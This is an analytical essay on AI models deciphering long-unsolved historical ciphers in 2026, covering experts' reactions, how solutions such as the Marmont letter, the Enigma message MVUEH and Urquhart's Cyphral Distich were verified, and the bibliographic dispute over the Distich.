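The codebreakers and historians who welcomed the AI solutions gave quite different reasons. The codebreakers talked mostly about the problems and how well the models had worked, neither of which depends on the plaintext being interesting. The historians hoped to read documents that had been inaccessible to them, so the contents mattered a great deal.

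### Long-standing problems

Tomokiyo told AFP, in a story that The Straits Times ran, "I'm excited long-time problems are now solved." On Cryptiana he made a larger claim, that "2026 will be remembered as a turning point for codebreaking of historical ciphers." AFP used "turning point" more narrowly, to describe AI helping non-specialists in a field that had belonged to scholars and dedicated hobbyists. Tomokiyo was writing about the solving of historical ciphers in general, by anyone, and he didn't say that the change was for the better.

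He had good grounds for the claim, even though AFP quoted it with more than two months of the year left. Most of the ciphers on his list had been solved in about a month, and nothing comparable had happened in the years he had kept the list. His excitement also makes sense because he had posted transcriptions and asked readers for help so that someone would solve these ciphers. A cipher qualifies for his list by being unsolved, regardless of its value to historians.

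Ciphers on Schmeh's Top 50 list were also solved. In February 1944 Walter Koehler, a German agent in the United States, sent Nazi intelligence five encrypted messages that decades of research had failed to solve. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026), a Swiss report that draws on Popular Mechanics, says that Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old Turkish cybersecurity researcher, deciphered all five in September 2026 using several AI models, including GPT-6 Astra. A few weeks later a Russian engineer solved a message from a bottle buried at Baltiysk, near Kaliningrad.

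Schmeh, who had spent years on the Koehler puzzle himself, wrote about both solutions on his blog. In the title of his Koehler post, he announced that another Top 50 mystery had been solved. He sounds pleased, though a title is weak evidence of how he felt.

Koehler's messages might well interest someone who studies wartime espionage. People who collect coded puzzles would have wanted the answer to the note in the bottle buried on the Baltic coast, even if its contents turned out to be trivial.

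### The quality of the work

Weierud was impressed mainly by the way Astra broke MVUEH. He called the break "simply amazing" and said that "as an old cryptanalyst, I am still in awe". He put his account online within two days of Leffen's first message to him. When he updated it on 19 September, he and his colleagues were still going through the model's logs and finding what he called "amazing details".

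One of these details concerned files that Weierud had spent several weeks researching. Astra had tried to trace the original message forms to find a better source for the ciphertext than the published transcription. Its logs include a note listing two volumes of radio messages in the German federal archives, with their shelfmarks. The shelfmarks were right, and they don't appear anywhere on Weierud's website. He thought the model had probably started from his announcement of the July finds, but he couldn't tell where it had got the references.

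This led him to write that Astra was behaving "like a very professional cryptanalyst and archive researcher". The comparison to a cryptanalyst has strong support, because the model chose a suitable message, wrote its own tools and produced a key that Weierud could check. There is less support for calling it an archive researcher. According to the same note, Astra had inspected catalogue records but had not found an image of the message as the quartermaster's station received it, and the archive's viewer had not shown it the relevant scans. Finding the right volumes is part of archive research and can take a person a long time, but a researcher then has to read them. The note ends with "No correspondence has been sent", so the model had not written to the archive to ask for the missing page either.

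Weierud is still an excellent witness, because he knew what others had tried and had no product to sell. He also had reason to be disappointed, since a newcomer's software had just done what he and his colleagues had failed to do, but he expressed no disappointment in his account.

Schneier was also impressed, and introduced the break to his readers on 22 September with the words "This is pretty amazing". Most of his post is a long quotation from Weierud's account, so his remark adds little independent weight to Weierud's. Two weeks earlier, Schneier had been less enthusiastic about Claude's proposed solution to the Cyphral Distich, saying only what kind of task AI was good at.

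None of this admiration depended on the message's content. MVUEH, for example, was hard to break, but its plaintext added almost nothing. It nearly repeats SIPVX, which codebreakers had been able to read since 2017, and adds a few mistakes. According to Ifeng's Chinese report *开发者借助OpenAI GPT-6 Astra，破译83年前德军无线电密文* (2026), the sender's name came out as WASCHBBSCH, probably through the radio operator's own mistake.

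The message therefore has nothing new for a historian of the Totenkopf division, but it is slightly more useful to a historian of Enigma, because somebody sent nearly the same request twice under two irregular keys. The reason isn't clear from the plaintext. Nobody could notice the puzzle until both messages could be read side by side, so the recovered key is more informative here than the text.

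### Newcomers

Church told AFP that he felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement when I saw the result". But he told Live Science, "I didn't believe it at first," because everyone has seen a model produce an outrageous claim. He changed his mind because he could test the solution mechanically, by applying the table of signs to the ciphertext and seeing whether French came out.

His pleasure resembles what hobbyists had long described, the excitement of seeing gibberish turn into a readable sentence, though he didn't have to learn the craft first. People disagree about whether this is good, but it clearly lets more people take part.

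The new people were more used to technical problems than most of the public, though. Church, Willis and Bozbulut work in cybersecurity, Leffen is a developer, and the solver of the bottle message is an engineer. Some of them probably knew better than most people how to set a model a long task and how far to trust the answer. A history enthusiast without a technical background might also solve a cipher with AI, but these cases don't show that.

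Not all of the newcomers left everything to the model. Bozbulut found a message in the US Coast Guard archives that resembled one of Koehler's. By comparing the texts, he and the models worked out that Koehler's key came from passages in a Dutch prayer book of 1893. Netzwoche doesn't separate his share of that work from theirs. But the breakthrough came from finding a related document, which is also how Biermann had been able to read the letters that Wallis couldn't.

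Established codebreakers welcomed the newcomers by spending time on their work. Weierud checked Leffen's break, Tomokiyo verified Church's solution, and Schmeh presented Bozbulut's to his readers. This fit their old habit of publishing unsolved messages for strangers to try.

The historical value of the text seems to have mattered little to the newcomers when they succeeded. Church was thrilled by a list of army positions that was mostly in print already. But he then wrote at some length about the war of 1809, so solving the letter at least gave him a reason to learn about the period.

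### The "Rosetta Stone" remark

The best-known comment from a historian is "A kind of Rosetta Stone", which Live Science used in its headline to describe the solution. It came from Michael Rowe, whom King's College London lists as Reader in European History, a senior academic post. Linternaute quotes his remark to Live Science in French, as "c'est un peu comme une pierre de Rosette". He then spoke of testing AI on a letter whose contents are already known. Live Science also reports that historians are excited about AI's potential to become a modern "Rosetta Stone" for coded messages.

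Al Bayan's *«حجر رشيد» جديد* (2026), a Dubai newspaper report that cites Live Science, explains the comparison in the same way. The real Rosetta Stone carries one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, so scholars could use the Greek to work out the hieroglyphs. For the Marmont letter, historians had Napoleon's order to Eugène and other correspondence from the same weeks, which they could compare with the plaintext to check the model's decipherment.

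This is a more modest idea than the one in Live Science's second sentence, where AI itself is the Rosetta Stone, a tool that might decipher coded documents in general. According to Linternaute and Al Bayan, Rowe sees this letter as a good test. If a model deciphers a letter correctly when historians know roughly what it should say, they have some reason to trust it with a letter they know nothing about.

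The comparison is still loose, because the Greek and Egyptian versions of one decree correspond closely, whereas Napoleon's order only tells Eugène what sort of letter to write. The other documents also helped more to confirm the model's answer than to find it.

Rowe's reason for welcoming the solution also implies, oddly, that the letter makes a better test the less news it contains. Most of it is an inventory that historians could check. According to Al Bayan, it places the Duke of Danzig's troops in Bavaria and Prince Poniatowski's Poles on the Vistula, where they threaten Kraków, and it puts the army in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, at about 80,000 men. The published record had not fully clarified some information about the Austrian forces or part of the advice to Marmont not to let a small force scare him. A biographer of Marmont might quote the advice, but it is unlikely to lead anyone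 to rewrite the history of the campaign.

### What one solution offers for other letters

People who follow historical ciphers had an older use for "Rosetta Stone", which suggests a more direct benefit. In 2022 a team that included Pierrot read an encrypted letter from the Emperor Charles V with help from a second coded letter. *Decoding an emperor's letter*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, called this "a Rosetta-Stone methodology". The blogger was not daunted by the cipher, which had about 120 symbols, and thought a well-paid person with a few decades to spare could make significant progress on it by hand. With the second letter, the blogger expected the work to go much faster.

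The Marmont letter could now do the same for others. In the French text that Linternaute quotes, Eugène opens by mentioning three earlier letters containing the orders and instructions that Napoleon had told him to pass on. Orders would probably interest a historian more than a list of armies. If those letters survive in cipher and Eugène used the same table for them, someone could read most of their text by looking up the signs that Church has published, without another six-hour search. Signs that don't occur in the solved letter would still need work. The same goes for any other letters Tant may have used to compile his partial table.

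Tomokiyo had described both the benefit and its limit a year earlier, in Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025). John Armstrong wrote coded letters from Paris to James Madison, then the American secretary of state. Many can be read with a key that codebreakers reconstructed from letters already decoded. But Armstrong wrote his letter of 20 February 1808 in a different code, so the editor of Madison's papers had to ask for help.

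How much one solution helps with reading other messages therefore depends on the system. Koehler's prayer book made five messages readable at once. A diplomat or general might keep the same table for months or years, so solving one letter can make a whole correspondence readable. But the key to MVUEH doesn't fit even the other solved messages from the same day.

Researchers who work with large collections had hoped for something like this before the September solutions. Michelle Waldispühl and her colleagues have gathered thousands of coded documents in a database, according to an article from the University of Oslo. One letter in the article shows what historians can gain when the plaintext is new to them. It turned out to be campaign propaganda from Emperor Maximilian II, who wanted to become king of Poland-Lithuania in the 1570s. He promised his supporters rewards and threatened the others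 with military force.

Waldispühl's colleague Beáta Megyesi, a computational linguist, also expected AI to help, though she was thinking of specialised tools. In an article on Hiru News, she says the researchers are developing more adaptable models that can handle many scripts and symbols. These would speed up transcription, but faster transcription alone isn't enough. One example in the article is a letter that an officer named von Wandersleben sent from the front during the Thirty Years' War, in which up to eight different symbols stand for the letter E. Reading it took trial and error and Waldispühl's knowledge of old German.

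Waldispühl's and Megyesi's hopes explain why a historian might care about a solved letter that is dull in itself. But neither was reacting to Astra or Claude in these articles, so their hopes shouldn't be counted as praise for the autumn's solutions. Linternaute similarly looks forward to AI reading coded private correspondence and other documents whose contents are completely unknown. Those documents have the most to offer a historian, but there may be nothing like an order from Napoleon to check the answers against.

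## What did they regret, and how widely is the regret shared?

Tomokiyo was excited but also had "mixed feelings, because AI seems to have solved these difficult problems so easily," he told AFP in a story The Straits Times ran. A fellow codebreaker, whom AFP doesn't name, had told him, "I feel useless."

These are different complaints. Tomokiyo was talking about how easy the solutions had been. He didn't object to machines solving ciphers or to newcomers getting the credit. The other codebreaker was talking about themselves. AFP's own explanation of that remark is that technology is "draining the satisfaction of being first to crack a cipher". The codebreaker may have meant that, but someone who loses a race usually feels beaten, and "useless" suggests that the codebreaker felt no longer needed.

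### Being first

Only one person or team can be the first to read a letter, and in about a month AI users were the first to read most of those on Tomokiyo's list. In November 2025, Tomokiyo wrote on Cryptiana that he had occasionally wondered "what it feels like to be the only person in the world" who knows the answer to a famous puzzle. He was thinking of Jim Sanborn, who created Kryptos, the coded sculpture at the CIA's headquarters. Knowing the answer had brought Sanborn unwanted guests and threats to his life, and he had fitted his home with panic buttons, motion sensors and cameras.

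Someone who solves an obscure diplomatic letter gets a safer version of the experience for the few hours or days before telling anyone. Church had it with the Marmont letter, so the pleasure still exists, though for different people. Established codebreakers could also use Astra or Claude themselves, but it probably wouldn't feel the same. Church had no training to compare it with, whereas someone who has spent years learning to solve ciphers may not regard the answer to a prompt as their own work.

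Codebreakers could never count on being first, either. Brown independently reached nearly the same text of the Perwich letter as Lasry's team, and a hobbyist working by hand could already lose to Lasry's software. But Lasry had written that software himself, so a hobbyist who lost to it could still admire his skill in codebreaking.

Losing the chance to be the first to read a letter seems the hardest loss to make up for, because that chance is gone once someone else has deciphered it. The comparison people often make with chess, which millions still play although a computer beat the world champion in 1997, offers little comfort because chess players can start a new game the next day. Archives hold other unread letters, and AI still can't solve some ciphers, but hobbyists now have to compete for them with anyone who has an AI subscription.

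### The worth of the skill

Tomokiyo's own work shows what years of practice can do. In 2020 he posted a Venetian ambassador's letter of 1552 with its old decipherment, because he couldn't work out which symbol stood for which part of the text. He succeeded in October 2025, after noticing two places where the writer had used the same symbol twice in a row and matching them with "ta ta" and "sa sa" in the decipherment. From there he identified the other recurring symbols one by one.

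Some of his guesses were wrong. He took one symbol for "in" and didn't discover that it meant "no" until he had nearly finished. Even "sa sa", which he had matched with the right symbols, was a misreading of "ha ha". He wrote on Cryptiana that it didn't seem so difficult "once the deed is achieved".

Hindsight of that sort can't fully explain what he told AFP a year later, because the work really had become easier, going by Weierud's comparison of Astra with human researchers. But hindsight does affect how other people judge the codebreakers who failed. Jaff (2026) announced the Vals AI result in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* and called the solution "quite embarrassing for humans in hindsight", although not everyone accepts that it is right. TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* (2026) also appeared under a different headline, which described AI as "quietly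 dunking on humans".

Neither phrase is fair to the people who hadn't read the Marmont letter. A commenter called KC on Schneier's blog found it interesting that the recovery was "just a time problem". If hardly anyone had spent time on the letter, its solution doesn't show that anyone lacked skill. MVUEH is a more uncomfortable case, because experts had tried to break it for 21 years. They had worked from a faulty transcription, but Astra had started from the same website.

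A better reply is that people still need the skill to tell good solutions from bad ones. Láng makes this point in an interview with Sciortino, which *A Nazi dispatch that remained secret for 85 years was deciphered* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives in English. He says AI can significantly speed up historians' work if its users have the necessary skills. Otherwise it tends to produce "a huge amount of supposed solutions" that experts then have to verify or discard.

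Sanborn had this trouble before September 2026. According to Tomokiyo's post about Kryptos, people sent Sanborn tens of thousands of meaningless AI-generated solutions, and he began charging $50 to keep the number down.

So an experienced codebreaker can still be useful to other people, but the skill may be worth less to the codebreaker. Someone who took up the hobby to decipher letters may not want to spend evenings checking the output of strangers' chatbots.

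### A puzzle that resists

Many people enjoy ciphers that somebody else has already solved. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website with simulations of historical machines, has run an Enigma Challenge since 2006. Participants need no expert knowledge, though the organisers recommend "logical thinking, patience, and some perseverance". By 24 July 2026, 370 participants from 46 countries had solved 2,512 messages between them, and 55 percent of the participants had solved eight to ten each.

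These figures only partly answer Tomokiyo. They average fewer than twenty participants a year, and the website compiled them two months before Astra broke a real Enigma message. They show that a small number of people liked solving known puzzles before the autumn, but not whether those people still do.

Experienced codebreakers set each other puzzles too. By 2019 they had worked through a series of online challenges in the Playfair cipher, which encrypts letters in pairs. The messages got shorter and therefore harder. Lasry solved a 50-letter message on the day it appeared, while Magnus Ekhall needed more than four months for a 30-letter one. Tomokiyo's running-key challenge, which Brown solved in February 2026, was another message whose author already had the plaintext. Even the Venetian letter is similar, since the archive held the decipherment and Tomokiyo's task was to find out how the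 cipher worked.

Nobody expects to learn a king's plans from a made-up challenge, as they might from an unread letter. The solver also knows that the challenge has an answer and that the setter considers it fair. An old letter comes with neither assurance, and some hobbyists will think that uncertainty is the best part.

The end of the Kryptos story suggests how much people value an unsolved puzzle. In September 2025 Jaret Kobek, a writer, and Richard Byrne, a playwright and journalist, looked for a hint to K4, the inscription's 97-character last part, in Sanborn's papers at the Smithsonian's Archives of American Art and found the original text. They telephoned Sanborn instead of publishing it. In November an anonymous bidder paid $963,000 for the secret and Sanborn's related papers. Tomokiyo wrote on Cryptiana that the buyer seemed unlikely to reveal the solution soon and that Kobek and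 Byrne didn't plan to.

That arrangement works because the few people who have the answer have chosen to keep quiet. But anyone may try the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list, and a solver who succeeds will naturally want to tell people. A hobbyist who wanted another year with that letter can still avoid looking at the solution, as people do with crosswords, but will know that someone has already read the letter.

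### Being needed

Tomokiyo and Weierud published their lists of unsolved messages to get them solved. In October 2025 Tomokiyo posted his transcription of a letter that Michel Le Tellier, a French minister, had sent to a general in Flanders in 1657. He thought the encrypted part might be a bit too short to solve, but said that if someone managed it, "I'd be eager to know." He set no conditions on how it was solved. By that measure, the autumn of 2026 was the best season the lists ever had. The codebreakers who had found, transcribed and described the ciphers contributed to that success, including those who had tried and failed to solve them.

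This is a strong reply to "I feel useless", but it works better for someone who compiles a list than for someone who only solves things from it. The solver contributed solutions, and if a model can produce one overnight, having solved other letters doesn't make the solver any more necessary for the next.

Solvers also enjoyed being asked. When the editor of Madison's papers needed help with a letter in October 2025, she turned to what Tomokiyo called "the cryptographic community". An editor with the same problem a year later might well try a model first. She might also go to a project such as Cyphersolver, which O'Sullivan describes as independent. It collects hundreds of encrypted documents and works on them with AI and other tools. There is no sign yet that editors have stopped asking hobbyists, and some hobbyists may use or contribute to such projects. But historians now have other places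 to go for help besides the small group of volunteers who had been almost the only people they could ask.

In September, though, the newcomers Leffen and Church approached the established codebreakers Weierud and Tomokiyo, despite already having what looked like readable text. They wanted the opinion of somebody who knew the material, which suggests that established codebreakers had kept their standing even where a model had done the solving.

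### How many people feel this way?

The several versions of this story online all come from one AFP report, sent from Tokyo, so they count as one piece of evidence. Digital Journal published it under AFP's byline early on 16 October 2026, and The Straits Times followed less than two hours later. TechCentral.ie ran the same text on 19 October under a different byline (Kitson, 2026, *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*). On the same day, TechRadar retold Church's part of the story and credited it to Japan Today.

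The headline also makes the feeling look more common than the story does. Without a name attached, "Mixed feelings" reads like a description of the whole community, but AFP took the words from Tomokiyo, who was speaking for himself. An AI-generated summary at the top of the Straits Times copy goes further by stating that "some" codebreakers have mixed feelings because puzzles are now solved "too easily". Tomokiyo had said "so easily", which expresses surprise and perhaps some disappointment, whereas "too easily" is a complaint that nobody in the story makes.

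The remark "I feel useless" is harder to assess. AFP got it from Tomokiyo and reported it without naming the speaker or describing the conversation, so readers can't tell whether it was a serious confession or a wry joke between friends. Tomokiyo probably did not invent it, since he corresponds with many of the people who solve historical ciphers and would hear such a remark sooner than almost anyone else. But it is only one person's remark.

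The historians in the AFP story express no regret. Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra leads a project to transcribe ten million pages of Hebrew manuscripts, and Julie Claustre leads one on the medieval records of Notre Dame in Paris. Both are enthusiastic about AI, but they use it to read ordinary handwriting in quantities that people could hardly manage, and AFP doesn't quote either of them on ciphers. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how they would feel if a chatbot finished something they had worked on for years.

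Breen comes closer, since he tried the new models on seventeenth-century coded letters himself. He responded by calling for AI companies, historians and funding agencies to start working together. He was asking for more of what had made Tomokiyo uneasy, but he assumed historians would be part of the work.

Weierud is the best comparison with Tomokiyo, because Astra had overtaken his work too, yet he reacted with awe instead of disappointment. Temperament and circumstances may each explain part of the difference. Weierud was writing about one message within days of its solution, while Tomokiyo was looking back on a month in which most of the ciphers on his list had been solved.

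Other reactions are harder to classify. The browser title of Kurfürst's Czech report describes cryptologists as "in shock", but the headline on the page mentions only that the messages had resisted researchers for over twenty years. Even shock would not amount to regret. Schneier's post on the Marmont letter drew six comments, three of them on the subject, and none of those three expressed regret. KC made the remark about time, another reader asked "What happens now?", and the third predicted that people would soon have a "Pocket SigInt Agency" on their desks, meaning their own small signals-intelligence service.

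Waldispühl, who works with coded letters professionally, had considered the possibility before it happened. In the Hiru News article, she described solving the von Wandersleben letter as a back-and-forth between the machine and a human validator, and added, "Maybe at some point AI can do it completely independently." She sounds curious about this, or at least untroubled. Unlike Tomokiyo, who was uneasy about good solutions, Láng complained about bad ones.

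Tomokiyo seems to be the only codebreaker who has publicly expressed regret under his own name, and he did so in half a sentence, after saying that he was excited. Regret may well be more common in private. Reporters mostly call people who have solved something, and a hobbyist who has lost interest has little reason to blog about it. The unnamed codebreaker's remark became public only because Tomokiyo repeated it to a journalist. It is reasonable to think that a few others feel the same, but the published evidence doesn't show that the regret is widespread.

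### The comparison with mathematics

AFP follows the quote "I feel useless" by noting that AI is surpassing people in pursuits "from mathematics to computer programming" and threatening many jobs. The threat to jobs hardly applies to historical ciphers, since most people who solve them never did it for a living. Mathematics is a closer comparison, because mathematicians also spend years on hard problems for their own sake.

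A mathematician could object that the real goal is understanding, and that solving a famous problem is only a proxy for it. On that view, AI could solve many problems without doing the field much good.

Most historians value the solution to a cipher for itself, because they want to read the plaintext. Cyphersolver, for example, deciphered a letter sent to the French dignitary Anne de Montmorency in December 1560, as France was approaching its wars of religion. The project recovered the key and read almost 99 percent of the text, according to O'Sullivan. The writer reports about two thousand armed Protestants at Clairac and a gathering of rebel captains at Nérac. A historian of the wars can use this information without knowing how the project found the key, whereas a mathematician who learns only that a conjecture is true still has to find out why.

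The same is true of a letter that Fra Giovanni of Lucca sent to the Emperor Ferdinand III in 1644. Its 231 number signs concealed a Polish commander's proposal to turn the prince of Moldavia against the prince of Transylvania, with two thousand Cossacks to help. Historians still have to judge whether the proposal was serious and what the emperor made of it, but they can't begin until the text is readable. A correct solution from Astra is as useful for that as one from Lasry.

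The objection about understanding applies better to the history of cryptology. People in that field want to know how clerks and diplomats used their ciphers, and recovering a key answers only part of that question. Tomokiyo studied Danzay's ciphers because the ambassador stayed in his post for four decades, and changes over that time might help explain French practice. In March 2026 he wrote on Cryptiana about Alexander von Greiffenklau, the emperor's representative in Constantinople, who resisted a new cipher in 1646. Greiffenklau warned that it would cause him "irreparable confusion and hindrance", since he and his copyist had no time for anything unfamiliar. A scholar learned this from his correspondence, and breaking the new cipher would not have revealed it. Similarly, Astra found the key to MVUEH but not the sender's reason for using that key.

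It also applies to the hobbyists, who often valued the plaintext as proof that they had understood the system. A page of readable French showed that they had done the slow work of figuring it out. If a model produces the page, hobbyists miss the part they enjoyed, even though historians lose nothing. This may be why Tomokiyo could be pleased that the problems were solved but uneasy about how.

Even so, he didn't blame anyone. Vals AI used an old cipher to test a model, but Leffen, Church and Willis were individuals trying messages that the codebreakers themselves had offered to the public.

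## How do experts check an AI solution, and which one is disputed?

An outsider can confirm that a key is right by applying it to the whole ciphertext, seeing whether readable text comes out, and comparing that text with what historians know about the people and events in it. This check doesn't depend on how the solver found the key, so experts can check a solution from Astra in the same way as one from Lasry.

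Church told Live Science that, for the Marmont letter, there was "essentially zero chance an incorrect key could produce coherent and historically consistent output".

The length of the letter supports him. A solver can give each of its 155 kinds of sign whatever meaning suits the sentence the first time it appears, but must then keep that meaning. The table therefore has to produce good French in the other 1,145 places without any further choices. A wrong table might produce the occasional French word, but it could hardly produce twenty-four rows of French.

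The solution's agreement with history is weaker evidence than its French text, because a solver who has read about the war of 1809 will naturally choose meanings that fit the war when more than one is possible.

Running Church's published script confirms that his table turns his transcription into his French text. The script starts from the transcription, so it can't detect cipher signs that Astra misread. To find those, a careful checker also has to look at the 1969 plate.

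### Why length and a strict rule matter

Suppose a note says only XQQZ, and each letter stands for another. The plaintext could be GOOD, NEED, KEEP or BOOK, and there is no way to tell which from the note alone. If the next word is ZQX, KEEP would turn it into PEK and BOOK would turn it into KOB, so both fail. GOOD gives DOG and NEED gives DEN, so choosing between them would take a longer note. By the usual estimate, an English message in this kind of cipher needs nearly 30 letters before only one sensible plaintext is left.

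More complicated ciphers need more text. When someone set a 22-letter challenge in the Playfair cipher in 2021, solvers posted possible solutions, but for some time nobody found a definitive one.

A flexible rule causes the same trouble. Suppose each number in a cipher picks out a word in the sentence "The duke used any sword which nobody kept", and the reader takes that word's first letter. The numbers 2, 4, 6 and 7 then spell DAWN. But if the solver allows for a careless clerk who might have miscounted by one word in either direction, each number can give three different letters. That makes 81 possible messages, including DUSK, TASK and TANK. A solver who expected an evening attack could get DUSK and take it as confirmation.

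Clerks made mistakes, so even a correct solution may have to assume a few errors. The checker has to count them and find out whether the solver has any reason for assuming them other than to get a particular letter.

In rare cases, a ciphertext has two correct plaintexts. In February 2026, Tomokiyo described on Cryptiana a system by Blaise de Vigenère, a sixteenth-century French diplomat, that combines two messages so that the recipient can read both.

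### What the validators did

The Straits Times doesn't describe what Tomokiyo checked when Church asked him to verify the Marmont solution. Tomokiyo was a good person to ask because he knew the French ciphers of the period and had no stake in the result. His earlier guess that the code had few entries fits Church's table of 155 signs, which slightly supports the solution.

Church published his files, so nobody has to rely on Tomokiyo's word. The sceptics on X whom Bored Panda mentions didn't dispute the plaintext either; they disputed only that it was new.

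Leffen wrote to Weierud on 15 September to ask for validation of the MVUEH solution. Weierud says it was "immediately clear" that the key and plaintext were correct.

He could be so sure even though the message has only 82 letters. Fourteen of them, the place name ROSENOW written twice, are weak evidence because Astra had searched for settings that would produce them. With about 159 quintillion possible keys, two or three wrong ones would probably produce those fourteen letters by chance. But the other 68 letters, which a wrong key would have turned into nonsense, also came out as German, and nearly all of them matched the related message SIPVX.

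The last eleven letters of the message are a further check, because they are readable only if the key puts the left-hand wheel's rare movement in the right place.

The transcription errors need more care, because a checker should be suspicious when someone corrects a ciphertext to fit a solution. In this case, though, a checker could compare the result with the plaintext of SIPVX, which was already known.

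### The Cyphral Distich

The disputed solution is to a poem by Sir Thomas Urquhart (1611–1660), a Scottish writer best known for translating Rabelais. Urquhart left two poems written entirely in numbers, which share 28th place in *The Top 50 unsolved encrypted messages*. The shorter one, the Cyphral Distich, is from his 1653 book *Logopandecteision* and has two lines of 32 numbers. The journal *Notes and Queries* presented it to readers as an open problem in 1899.

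On 31 August 2026, Jaff announced on the Vals AI website that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved the cipher. The plaintext begins "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND / MAKE HIM THE SUPREME RULER OF ...".

According to Jaff, earlier solvers had tried frequency analysis and various kinds of substitution. They were looking for a table that would turn numbers into letters, but under Claude's rule there isn't one. The cipher comes right after 32 petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations. The first number in a line refers to the first petition, the second to the second, and so on. Each number identifies a word in its petition, and the first letter of that word goes into the plaintext.

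The first line begins 5, 3, 27. The fifth word of the first petition starts with O, the third word of the second with G, and the 27th word of the third with O. The same number can therefore stand for different letters. A later 5, for example, gives the N in KING.

Claude had two clues. Urquhart emphasized the number 32 in his book, and the verse that accompanies the cipher promises honest readers their "own heart's wishes". Many of the petitions end by describing the request as a wish, a desire or a hope.

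Jaff writes in the introduction to his post that Claude solved the cipher "within a day", but his description of the solution gives a time of 44 minutes, without any intervention from him. Schneier repeated the shorter figure. The longer one may include the time Claude spent looking over other ciphers before choosing this one, though Jaff doesn't explain the difference.

He had ruled out ciphers with several plausible answers and told Claude to avoid ones that already had solutions. He also steered it away from the hardest problems, such as the last part of Kryptos. He doesn't name the leading models that had failed earlier, and he doesn't think they would necessarily have failed on the Distich, since the clue is "actually extremely simple".

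Jaff calls the result "extremely self-verifying", partly because each line of the plaintext has exactly 32 letters. The line length is not evidence, because the rule turns every number into one letter, so any plaintext it produced would have 32 letters to a line. The rhyme of AND with LAND is better evidence, and so is the prayer for Charles II, since Urquhart was a committed Royalist.

The best evidence is how little flexibility the rule allows. Jaff reports only one exception, that the Latin phrase *hinc inde* has to count as a single word. If plain counting produces the other 63 letters, chance can't explain why the result is a rhyming prayer.

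### Did Urquhart's book contain the cipher?

Schneier shared the news in a post on 9 September. The first commenter, "foo", wrote "Not sure what's going on here" and linked to a document on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to its web address, the document is a refutation dated 1 September, the day after Jaff's announcement.

Later in the thread on Schneier on Security (2026), KC quoted a Wikipedia passage. According to it, "the author" had inspected the 1653 book in the British Library and found no cipher after the last petition, only decorative flourishes, Latin phrases and a closing statement. KC found the passage "a little confabulated", because it gave no source and KC couldn't tell who the author was. But KC also noticed that Vals AI had used an 1834 edition. Another commenter, "lurker", suggested there might be unauthorised copies of Urquhart's book with "dodgy additions".

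The choice of copy matters because the rule depends on counting words. If a later edition changed the order of the petitions, or split a word in two, some numbers would point to the wrong letters. The rule could then fail on the original even though it worked on the reprint.

If someone other than Urquhart had made up the cipher and added it to the book later, the solution would still be right, because that person must have chosen the numbers to spell the prayer. But the cipher would not be Urquhart's, and it might be much less than 373 years old.

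The next day, a commenter called kjfriedo replied on Schneier's blog that the rule reproduces the plaintext from the petitions in the order used by the 1834 edition. The National Library of Scotland has a 1653 copy recorded as containing the Distich, but the British Library's copy lacks it. kjfriedo concluded that the difference lay between individual copies and did not disprove the solution. *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, a Slovak article published under the same name on the Czech website Root.cz, describes the cipher as apparently solved but the solution as raising a new bibliographic problem.

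This would explain how a careful reader could look for the cipher and not find it. According to the catalogue of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, the online transcription of Urquhart's book comes from images of the British Library copy. Anyone who checked that transcription, the most convenient version of the 1653 text, would have been reading a version without the cipher.

kjfriedo's answer is reasonable but incomplete. It rests on a record of the Scottish copy, and nobody in the thread reports having counted the words in that copy. On 14 September, with these comments already online, Schneier added a note to his post: "I'm not sure if this result is correct."

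### The longer poem

Claude also applied the idea to Urquhart's other poem, the Cyphral Octastich, from his book *The Jewel* (1652). Each of its 285 numbers refers to a page instead of a petition. The plaintext is another prayer for Charles II, eight lines long, followed by "Amen, so be it".

This solution initially looks weaker than the first. Of the 275 positions that Claude counted as readable, 44 are off by one to three words. Claude attributes these discrepancies to details of the online text, such as hyphenated words and a Greek phrase that the transcribers left out. Every number from the 159th onwards refers to the page before the correct one, and nine letters in the fifth line make no sense.

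A solver who can assume 44 miscounts could make a false plaintext fit, as with DAWN and DUSK. But the other 231 positions pass a stricter test than the rule requires, because in each one Urquhart's number points to the first word on the page that starts with the right letter. A checker can therefore work backwards from a letter of the prayer, finding the first word on the page that begins with it and predicting Urquhart's number. This would not work at 231 positions if the plaintext were false.

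The habit also fits Kent Ramliden's earlier counts of the numbers, which Schmeh published in ScienceBlogs' *revisited thomas urquharts encrypted poems* (2019). In the Octastich, 1 was the most common number, and larger numbers were generally rarer. Schmeh guessed that the low numbers stood for letters and the high ones for whole words. Claude's rule explains the pattern more simply, because a writer who always takes the first suitable word on a page usually doesn't have to count far.

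kjfriedo checked the most difficult part against scans of a 1652 copy in Glasgow. The nine unreadable letters came out exactly as Claude had reported them, as CONERTHTO. This is good evidence that Claude was following the rule and not adjusting it to make sense, because a solver who was willing to cheat would have cheated there. An anonymous commenter later proposed that "Conerth" was a family name, which shows how tempting it is to tidy up a gap.

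The scans also showed that the Glasgow copy has no missing or duplicate page near where the numbering slips. Claude had suggested that Urquhart might have used one page twice, which would explain both the slip and how he fitted 285 numbers to a book with 284 numbered pages. kjfriedo added that where the slip starts depends on how one counts a word broken across two lines, and that nobody had yet checked all 285 numbers against a physical copy.

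The most experienced codebreaker to comment was David Oranchak, who had presented the solution to one of the Zodiac ciphertexts in 2020. On 7 November he posted a link to a video in which he explains how to verify both poems step by step. He wrote that Claude's solutions "do appear to be correct". But he had traced the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 edition of *The Jewel*, and he asked for help finding where the ciphers first appeared.

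kjfriedo had named earlier copies of both books in the same thread two months before. Oranchak may have missed those comments, or he may have wanted to see the pages for himself. Either way, his question is about the history of the books, and he accepts the rule. Schneier's note of doubt is nearly eight weeks older than Oranchak's comment, and the case for the solutions has become stronger since. They are very probably right, although someone still needs to publish the page of the 1653 book with the Distich on it.

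### What the logs leave out

Weierud could confirm the key to MVUEH without knowing how Astra had found it. But he still couldn't tell where Astra had got the two correct shelfmarks for the German federal archives, RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b, or identify the "private collection" it had traced the received messages to.

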